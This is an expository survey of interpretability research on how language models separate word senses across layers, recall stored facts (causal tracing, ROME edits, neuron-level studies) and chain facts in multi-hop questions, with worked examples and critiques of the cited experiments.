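One common test is the Word-in-Context task (WiC). Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe for this task on the target word's vector at every layer. The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the model and then fell, though the fall need not mean that the model loses the sense. At the depth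 where the probe did best, the logit lens still spread its probability over many next tokens, so the vector contained information about the sense before that information had narrowed the prediction.

### From encoders to decoders

Earlier work on BERT often found word senses in the upper layers. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so its vector at each position has to describe the word at that position through the last layer. In a decoder-only model, the vector has to become a prediction of the next word by the last layer.

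Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, compared the two designs on WiC without training a probe. They measured the cosine similarity between the target word's two vectors and counted the meanings as the same if it exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold for each layer using 638 practice items. On the 1,400 test items, guessing gives 50% accuracy and people score 80%. BERT-large did best at layer 22 of 24, with 71.0%. Llama 2 did best at layer 11 of 32, with 63.6%, and got worse in later layers.

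The causal mask hurt Llama 2 when the clue came after the target word. In WiC, the target is the first word of its sentence in 14.3% of the noun cases and 19.2% of the verb cases, which leaves a decoder no context. The researchers therefore gave Llama 2 each sentence twice and took the word's representation from the second copy. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, and the best layer moved from 11 to 8, or 25% depth.

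They also tested the token just before the target in the second copy, and accuracy there kept rising with depth. The target is the next word at that position, so the late layers do encode its sense, as part of predicting it. Liu, Kong and colleagues conclude that the model first interprets the current word and then predicts the next one.

Even in BERT, the advantage of the upper layers may not be general. Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, trained sense probes on the 12-layer BERT-base. With short sentences in which the target was always the second word, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", the probes did best in the middle and upper layers. With longer sentences and varying positions, accuracy was about the same at every layer on one dataset and poor at every layer on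 another, which had only one sentence per sense. The researchers suspect that uneven or scarce training data hurt the probes, so these results are weak evidence of how BERT itself handles longer sentences.

### The best layer varies by model family

A large angle between "bank" in a money sentence and "bank" in a river sentence proves little on its own, since any two different sentences will push a word's vectors apart. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 21 models. They used 100 English homonyms, which are words with unrelated meanings, and had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of two meanings. Their disambiguation score compares uses of a word in the same sense with uses in different senses:

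$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

$S$ is 90 minus the average angle, in degrees, between the word's vectors in two sentences. $B$ is the same quantity for randomly chosen words from those sentences. Subtracting $B$ from $S$ corrects for anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions whatever the words are. Suppose two money uses of "bank" are 50° apart on average, a money use and a river use are 65° apart, and random words are 80° apart in both comparisons. The score is (40 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 15, close to the best that recent decoders achieved.

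| Family | Depth of the best layer, English | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B to 8B) | 19–25% | 14.8–16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B to 7B) | 29–39% | 14.0–15.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (base and large) | 42–50% | 24.4–25.3 |
| BERT (base and large) | 58–63% | 18.5–20.8 |
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 71–100% | 8.4–15.8 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that no single depth is best. The newer decoders peaked well before the midpoint, while GPT-2 peaked near the end. BERT-large did best at layer 15 on this score but at layer 22 in the WiC comparison, so a model's apparent peak can shift by more than a quarter of its depth depending on the words and measure used. The scores also show how much a decoder loses by reading only what comes before a word. DeBERTa-v3-large, which can use the whole sentence, outscored a Llama model with 8 billion parameters despite having only 434 million.

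Grammar accounts for some of the early separation. Half of the homonyms had meanings with different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. Models separated these more clearly than homonyms whose meanings shared a part of speech. In English, this advantage peaked at an earlier layer than the overall score in almost every model. A model can therefore begin to separate the two uses of "fly" by distinguishing a noun from a verb, before it has done much with the rest of the context.

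The best depth also varied by language. For Chinese homonyms, the three Llama models scored highest at 75–100% depth, but their scores were low (5.6 to 6.7) and levelled off over the middle and upper layers, so the exact position of the peak means little. In *Bidirectional Transformer Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words in Context*, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) studied Spanish nouns in BERT-type models. According to Ma and colleagues, that study also found that the way the distance between an ambiguous word's vectors changes across layers depends on the model's architecture and size.

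### Senses that separate and then reconverge

These studies examined a word's vectors but not how they relate to the model's predictions. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra measured both in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs for homonyms and 86 to 94 for words whose newer meaning grew out of an older one, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

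At each layer, they took the residual stream at the target word in both sentences and calculated the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They also applied the logit lens to both vectors and calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions. The homonyms were furthest apart in the middle layers of all three models:

| Cosine distance | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
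|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The predictions, by contrast, kept diverging. In GPT-2, the KL divergence averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. Some values for Llama were infinite, so for the two larger models the researchers ranked the values on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical rank rose from 0.14 in the early layers to 0.82 in Llama's late layers and 0.89 in Qwen's. Words like "mouse" showed nearly the same pattern as the homonyms.

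Grouping the layers hides some detail. Scott and colleagues chose the borders between groups after looking at the results, and the middle group covers layers 15 to 48 of Qwen's 64. In Llama, the early distance was already close to the peak, so most of the separation arose in the first quarter of the model. Qwen's distance rose again in the last layer, to 0.50.

### How vectors can converge while predictions diverge

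Cosine distance treats every direction in the residual stream alike, but the unembedding responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A small difference between two vectors can therefore change the output more than a large one.

Suppose the stream has three numbers, and the first is the same for both senses of "bank". The vocabulary has only two tokens, "loan" and "muddy". Their unembedding rows are (0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, −4), so the unembedding uses only the third number.

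| | Money sense | River sense | Cosine distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (2, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 bits |
| Late layer | (2, 0, 0.5) | (2, 0, −0.5) | 0.12 | 5.6 bits |

In the middle layer, the vectors for the two senses differ in a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding's output, so both vectors give "loan" and "muddy" equal probability. By the late layer, the difference is smaller but lies in a direction that does affect the output. The money sense now gives "loan" a probability of 98%, and the river sense gives "muddy" the same probability.

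Comparing the logits by cosine does not fully solve the problem. In Llama and Qwen, but not in GPT-2, the two sets of logits also moved somewhat closer together in the late layers. Most tokens in the vocabulary get low scores after either sense of "bank", and these thousands of low scores can dominate the cosine, even though softmax gives almost all the probability to the few highest scores.

The rise in KL divergence may also be an artifact of leaving out normalization. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding, but they do not mention the normalization that the model applies in between. The stream usually gets longer with depth. If we triple the length of both late vectors in the example, the cosine distance stays at 0.12 but the KL divergence rises to 17.3 bits. Without normalization, late predictions would therefore look further apart than they are.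 The omission would also help explain why some of Llama's late distributions put nearly all their probability on one token.

If the reconvergence is real, it matters for software that compares texts by the cosine similarity of late-layer vectors, as many search systems do. It might also explain a 2024 finding by Capone and colleagues that instruction-tuned models' ratings of similarity between word meanings agreed moderately with people's ratings but poorly with the models' own internal vectors. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) gives the result as a reason not to inspect only the last layer, and the toolkit reports every layer.

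### What came before the word

In a decoder, the vector at a homonym can reflect its sense only if the clue comes before it. In several of the test sentences, the clue comes after. For example, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen", so the vectors at "pen" must be identical too. The same is true of "cast" in "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing".

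Both pairs still passed the researchers' checks for all three models. One check required a KL divergence above 0.5 between the next-token predictions in the two sentences. The divergence at "pen" would be zero, so the check must have used predictions from a later position. Pairs like this lower the average distance by the same proportion at every layer, so they cannot create a peak in the middle layers, but they provide no evidence about where senses separate.

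Other pairs give only weak clues. After "The blue pen" and "The large pen", a reader could not yet tell that the second pen holds pigs, and the vectors may differ more because of "blue" and "large" than because of the two meanings of "pen". Many pairs put the clue first, as in "She wore a gold ring" and "Please ring the doorbell", but these two uses of "ring" differ in part of speech as well as meaning.

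To rule out effects of word order and grammatical role, Scott and colleagues also measured unambiguous words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the only model with this control, the distances were much smaller than for homonyms. But they followed a similar curve:

| Llama-3.2-3B, median distance | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
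| Homonyms | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Difference | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

When a word keeps its meaning across contexts, its representations also move apart and then partly back together, so this curve is not specific to ambiguity. If we treat this control as a rough baseline, the extra distance for homonyms is largest in the early layers. That agrees with Ma and colleagues, who found that the same model's best layer was at 21% depth after correcting for same-sense uses.

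The control is a poor baseline because a reordered sentence keeps the same words, while the homonym sentences share few. A better one would put an unambiguous word into two unrelated sentences. The researchers also did not correct for anisotropy, but they cite earlier work in which decoder vectors in general were most alike in the middle layers, which would make the peak harder to produce by accident.

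### Patching and ablating the target word

To test whether a difference between vectors affects the output, Scott and colleagues used 66 to 86 pairs of sentences per model, each pair containing the same homonym in different senses but at the same position. They replaced the homonym's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, one layer at a time. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector.

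| Matching tokens | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The researchers conclude that late vectors determine the output even though they look more alike, but for the last layers this result is nearly automatic. A patch at the final layer can affect only the prediction at its own position, because later positions read from earlier layers. Such a high match therefore implies that the researchers measured predictions at the target word, where a late patch replaces almost everything that goes into the output. The result still confirms that similar vectors can produce very different predictions.

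The early and middle layers are more informative. Pairs could enter this test with up to 40% of their top tokens in common, so the early patches may have changed very little. After an early patch, the remaining layers still attend to the surrounding sentence and bring its context back in. By the middle layers, much of the context that matters for the next token has already reached the target word, so a patch there carries over more than the word's sense. For example, the words that follow "The steep bank" and "The local bank" would differ somewhat even if "bank" had only one meaning.

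In a third experiment, the researchers zeroed the residual stream at one layer and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing an early layer removed almost all of the distance between the two contexts' vectors, but zeroing a late one removed only about 10%. In Qwen, zeroing a layer up to about layer 30 also removed nearly all of the distance, and zeroing one near the end removed about 5%. In Llama, zeroing a layer at any depth removed at most about 14% of the distance, but it made the model's predictions for the two contexts almost the same, removing 95–100% of the KL divergence between them.

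Scott and colleagues found no feature of the architectures that explains this, since Llama resembles Qwen more than GPT-2 does. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Lad and colleagues, whose models performed almost as well without a middle layer, but the two interventions are probably not comparable. Lad and colleagues removed only what a layer adds to the stream, whereas zeroing the stream itself, if that is what Scott and colleagues did, also erases everything that earlier layers added.

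### The word's form remains

However clearly a model separates two senses of "bank", it continues to represent them as the same word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this in nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 words from a corpus with hand-labelled senses. They compared MLP neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared the target word, its meaning, both or neither. Their ratio shows how much more a shared form contributes to the similarity than a shared meaning:

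$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}} - M_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{M_{\text{same word, same sense}} - M_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair. An $R$ above zero means form matters more than meaning. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, and it stayed above zero at every layer of every model. The money and river senses of "bank" would therefore typically be more similar to each other than either is to a synonym.

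Fewer than 1% of the neurons distinguished strongly between a word's senses. Ait Hou and Hwa ablated the neurons in GPT-2 that were selective for one of two senses. Perplexity on sentences with the targeted sense rose by 0.55 for one sense and 2.62 for the other, while perplexity on sentences with the untargeted sense changed by only 0.10. Ablating an equal number of neurons that responded alike to both senses had little effect on perplexity for either. A whole-vector measure such as cosine distance may therefore miss a distinction that is clear in only a few neurons.

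### Blended words

Anthropic researchers found a much sharper change than any of the studies of real homonyms when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blend of the embeddings of two country names. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the activation shifted abruptly to one country or the other.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens readout changed at about the same depth. After the first few layers, the lens showed the country for unblended inputs but neither country for ambiguous ones. By 38% depth, one of the two countries ranked highly even for the most ambiguous blends. The switch became sharp at somewhat earlier layers along the two countries' J-lens directions than in the activation as a whole. Prompts that settled on different countries were also more clearly separated along those directions.

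This shows that a model can turn a graded input into a nearly all-or-none choice partway through its layers. It is weaker evidence about how a model settles the sense of "bank". A blend is ambiguous about which word it is, and most of the evidence for one country over the other was already in the input vector, so the layers could amplify it. But "bank" has a single embedding that training has fitted to all its uses, and attention has to bring in the evidence from other positions.

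A model also does not have to settle on one sense when the preceding text gives few clues. After "The bank", it will predict best if it divides its probability between words that suit a lender and words that suit a river. Researchers could test how a model handles natural ambiguity by keeping the word fixed, strengthening the preceding clues step by step, and checking whether the word's vector changes gradually or abruptly.

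Taken together, results on the 32-layer Llama 2 suggest that the model joins the fragments of a real word before it most clearly distinguishes the word's senses. Kaplan and colleagues could best extract words from their joined fragments at layers 5 to 7, and Liu, Kong and colleagues could best distinguish senses at layers 8 to 11. "Disambiguation early" therefore fairly describes when context starts to affect a word, but not when its senses are clearest. In the newer decoder-only models, the layers that best distinguish senses mostly lie between about 20% and 60% depth, after the fragments have joined.

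## Recalling a stored fact

To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model needs information that isn't in the text, so some of its layers have to supply it from their weights. Because of the causal mask, the model has access to the company's full name at "Music" but not to "is owned by", so anything it retrieves there has to be useful for many possible continuations. It can combine the subject (Beats Music) with the relation (who owns it) to find the attribute (Apple) only at the end of the prompt.

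The best-known account of this process comes from two studies, published in 2022 and 2023, that mainly used GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. In this account, MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, and attention later moves the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Later experiments support this outline, but how much MLPs and attention each contribute varies by model.

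### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the activations that matter most for a fact. It takes three runs of the model. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", in which the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation, at one layer and one position, to its saved value. Two differences in the probability of the correct answer $o$ summarise the result:

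$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 30% to 5%, and restoring one activation raises it to 17%. The total effect of the noise is 25 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that activation is 12 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had the largest effect at layer 15 (31% depth), recovering 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues recovered at most 6.6 points by restoring only the MLPs at that token, and at most 1.6 by restoring only attention. Restoring the prompt's last token in the final layers also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the output, and attention mattered more there.

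Restoring the vector at layer 15 gives later layers a clean copy of the subject's name, from which they could retrieve the fact themselves, so a strong effect there does not show that the model has already retrieved it. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did, so the effect of restoring the lowest layers must depend on the MLPs in between. Holding attention fixed in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

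Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs add a subject's properties to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. However, their evidence was an average over many facts, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual facts do not show the average pattern.

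### Enrichment and extraction

A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the subject to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their account has three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of its attributes.
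2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

To find the order in which the last token receives information about the subject and the relation, they stopped it from attending to selected earlier tokens, a method they call attention knockout. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could pass through the next. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and the largest reduction came from blocking them in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the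 subject.

Geva and colleagues studied enrichment by applying the logit lens at the subject's last token. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics" and "Stark". For each subject, they measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, after excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The best of each subject's token embeddings reached only 19% on average.

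Most of the increase came from MLPs. Zeroing the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive early layers lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. But the measure counts associated words whether or not they reflect correct facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

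To find where the model extracts the answer, researchers applied the unembedding to each layer's attention output at the last token of the prompt. The answer ranked first in at least one layer's attention output in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment was complete, the model extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

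Attention may do more than copy the answer, since some factual associations appear to be in the attention weights as well as in the MLPs. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the logit lens readout at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues also examined the heads' weights without running the model on a prompt. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights directly mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 (50–94% depth).

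The low rank is weaker evidence than the weights, because the logit lens can miss an answer that the subject's vector already contains in other coordinates. In that case, the heads would mostly be moving the answer to the last token and converting it into token space.

### MLPs as key-value memories

Both studies build on a proposal from 2021 that MLPs work as key-value memories. If we write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons, it looks like this:

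$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is that neuron's output weights. The neuron's input weights act as a key, and its activation depends on how well $x$ matches them. Its output weights are the value it adds to the residual stream. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. In the simplest version, one neuron would activate on Beats Music and add a vector that makes "Apple" more likely.

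Meng and colleagues used a different version, in which the activations of all the neurons together form the key $k$. The MLP's second matrix $W$ then converts this key into a value, $v = Wk$. To test whether the weights store facts in this way, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes $W$ so that a chosen key $k_*$ produces a new value $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

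To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editing method would compute a key for the Space Needle by averaging the neurons' activations at "Needle" over 50 short random openings. Optimisation then finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it continues "Space Needle is a". The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys.

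Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value because its key is at right angles to the edited one. The value for a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% of the change made for the Space Needle. Editing one fact can therefore change others whose keys overlap with that fact's key.

On a test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer in 22.2% of cases before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score alone is weak evidence of where a model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues report that on harder, counterfactual statements, ROME's edits carried over to rewordings without affecting other subjects, whereas earlier methods achieved only one or the other.

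### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers identified by tracing are not reliably the best ones to edit, and that changing weights elsewhere can alter the same fact. Many researchers had treated successful edits as confirmation that they had found a fact's location, but a successful edit at the traced layer does not show that the edit had to be made there, or that stronger tracing effects lead to better edits.

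This is less puzzling because ROME adds a vector optimised to produce "Paris" to the stream, rather than removing the stored association between the Space Needle and Seattle. Later layers may respond to that vector wherever it enters. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, and if they are right, edits should work at several layers. Hase and colleagues' result therefore does not refute the idea that MLPs store facts, but it removes one reason to believe that tracing finds the particular layer where a fact is stored.

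The edits can also be narrow. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2-7B with symmetrical relations and synonyms. If an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, for example, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. ROME scored much lower on both tests than on the edited statements. The paper concludes that the edit changes only the association between the exact tokens involved, and it describes these associations as brittle patterns of "token expression". This result follows partly from the method, because the edited key belongs to one subject and a prompt that begins with Rome produces a different key.

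### Facts in individual neurons

If a model recalls a fact through several components, researchers may not find a single location for it. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that independent components each contribute part of the answer in GPT and Pythia models. Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit of "Apple", and the best alternative has a logit of 3. Removing any one component leaves "Apple" with a logit of 4, so the model still predicts it. The model gets the answer wrong only if we remove at least two.

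In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined this kind of recall neuron by neuron in models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier researchers had mostly studied which texts make a neuron fire, and found that many neurons respond to inputs unrelated to one another. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This leaves much less to interpret, because each neuron adds the same fixed vector every time, scaled by its activation.

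One neuron in layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers shows the difference between what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds. It adds "John" for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two prompts have little in common. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

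Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones the model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model answer wrongly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths that researchers can interpret. The "John" neuron also shows that editing such a path is risky, because any change to its output vector would affect both facts and any others that use it.

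When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that a fact could be stored in any of several middle layers, because the added vector would have much the same effect on the layers above. It is harder to reconcile with the drift between layers that motivated the tuned lens. Both findings could be right if much of the drift is a shift common to all texts, which would leave the meaning of a single neuron's contribution mostly unchanged.

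*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also supports the case for studying neurons directly. When the researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's mixture-of-experts layers on each run, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that accounts for nearly all their effect.

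Larger models may still be harder to trace. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. This measurement covers prediction in general, so it doesn't directly show how many neurons a model needs to recall a single fact.

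Multiple paths would also make facts hard to delete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Other architectures and languages

The split between MLPs and attention does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are key to factual recall in GPT-based models, but found that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen-based ones.

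*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing and knockout experiments on the multilingual models XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. The first two are decoder-only, while mT5 reads the prompt with one stack of layers and writes the answer with another. Restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token helped recover the correct answer in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, even for English prompts. Near the output, both MLPs and attention mattered in all three models. In the decoder-only models, late MLPs also extracted answers in most languages, although attention did most of the extraction in English.

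Subject information still reached the last token mainly in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL, but relation information did not always arrive before it. In EuroLLM and mT5, blocking the non-subject tokens did the most damage at two depths, one early and one late.

To find out when the choice of language enters the process, Fierro and colleagues took the vector at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it at the same layer and position in another prompt. The later layers could then combine the English prompt's vector with the subject of the second prompt. In the two decoder-only models, the answer depended on the depth of the patch. For a vector from an English prompt about the capital of France, the typical results were:

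| Depth of the patch | Second prompt | Answer | What the inserted vector supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París" | The relation |
| Just before extraction | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the language |
| After extraction | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Paris" | The answer itself |

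In the middle layers, the vector at the last token encodes the relation, in this case that the answer is a capital, but not yet the language of the answer. The model adds the language later, shortly before it extracts the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same depth.

The second row also shows that an English request works on a subject the model has processed in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that subject enrichment is largely independent of language, while extraction is tied to the language of the answer. So a model might have the right information about a subject and still fail to express it in a particular language. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because they included only facts the models already recalled correctly. The inserted vectors also always came from English prompts, so it is unclear whether a request in Turkish would work equally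 well on a subject in Arabic.

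## Chaining facts across layers

To continue "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model needs two facts: spiders spin webs, and spiders have eight legs. The text never mentions a spider. Researchers call "spider" the bridge entity, because it answers the first half of the question and is the subject of the second half. If we treat each relation $r$ as a function that turns one entity into another, the answer to a two-hop question is

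$$e_2 = r_1(r_0(e_0))$$

Here $e_0$ is the web, $e_1 = r_0(e_0)$ is the spider, and $e_2$ is the number eight. A three-hop question has two bridge entities, and a four-hop question has three.

A model that writes out its reasoning can produce "spider" as text. That token enters the first layer on the next pass, so the model then only has to recall the second fact. A model that has to answer immediately must get to the answer in one pass through its layers. It might look up the two facts one after the other, or it might have learned a direct link from webs and legs to "8" and never represent a spider.

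### The hop-by-hop account

In the hop-by-hop account, the model works out the bridge entity first, and later layers use it to look up the second fact. If the second lookup depends on the first, the model needs enough layers left to do it after the bridge entity appears.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed that some failures happen because the bridge entity appears too late. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes, which has a model describe one of its own activations, and found that the bridge entity became readable in early layers and the answer in later ones.

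Suppose a 32-layer model can look up people's spouses only in layers 12 to 20. If it identifies John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" by layer 10, it can then look up his spouse. If it identifies him only at layer 22, the layers that could look up his spouse have already run. The same model could still answer "Who performed Imagine?" and "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" correctly as separate questions.

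To test this explanation, the researchers developed back-patching. They ran the model on a question it got wrong, saved the vector from a later layer, and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer of a second run. In our example, they might insert the vector from layer 22 at layer 8, so that layers 9 to 20 could use "Lennon". Back-patching corrected many of the wrong answers, so the model had often computed helpful information that its remaining layers could not use.

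A question counts as corrected if any of many layer combinations produces the right answer, which makes success easier than with one combination chosen in advance. Back-patching also gives the model extra processing, since some layers handle the information twice. The corrected answers are consistent with the model having identified the bridge entity too late, but they could also come from a second attempt at the first hop.

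### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a two-hop question, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers used attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the output. The graph for this question contained a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". The researchers treated this path as a hypothesis and tested it by replacing the Texas features with features for California, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

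The graph also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two paths can operate together, so finding an intermediate step does not prove that the model relies only on it. The replacement is better evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a direct link from Dallas could not produce Sacramento.

### Swapping the bridge entity

The strongest causal evidence comes from the July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tested many questions on several models. The researchers used the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation. When they swapped "spider" and "ant" this way while the model processed the question about web-spinning animals, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

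Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. If the swap had merely pushed its own word into the output, the model would have answered "ant", and general damage to the activation would have been unlikely to produce an ant's exact number of legs. The later layers must have used the inserted concept to retrieve the matching fact.

Across 50 two-hop prompts, the swap produced the answer for the new bridge entity in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models may still have used a bridge entity in the failed trials, since swaps often fail when the source concept is only weakly active.

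The researchers also compared this swap with one that exchanged the answers, such as "8" and "6". Swapping the bridge entity took effect earlier by about 17% of the model's depth, or about ten layers in a 60-layer model. This comparison is more informative than the order in which two words appear in a readout because it measures when each concept can still affect the output. Once the model has retrieved the number of legs, replacing the animal should have little effect, but replacing the number should still change the answer.

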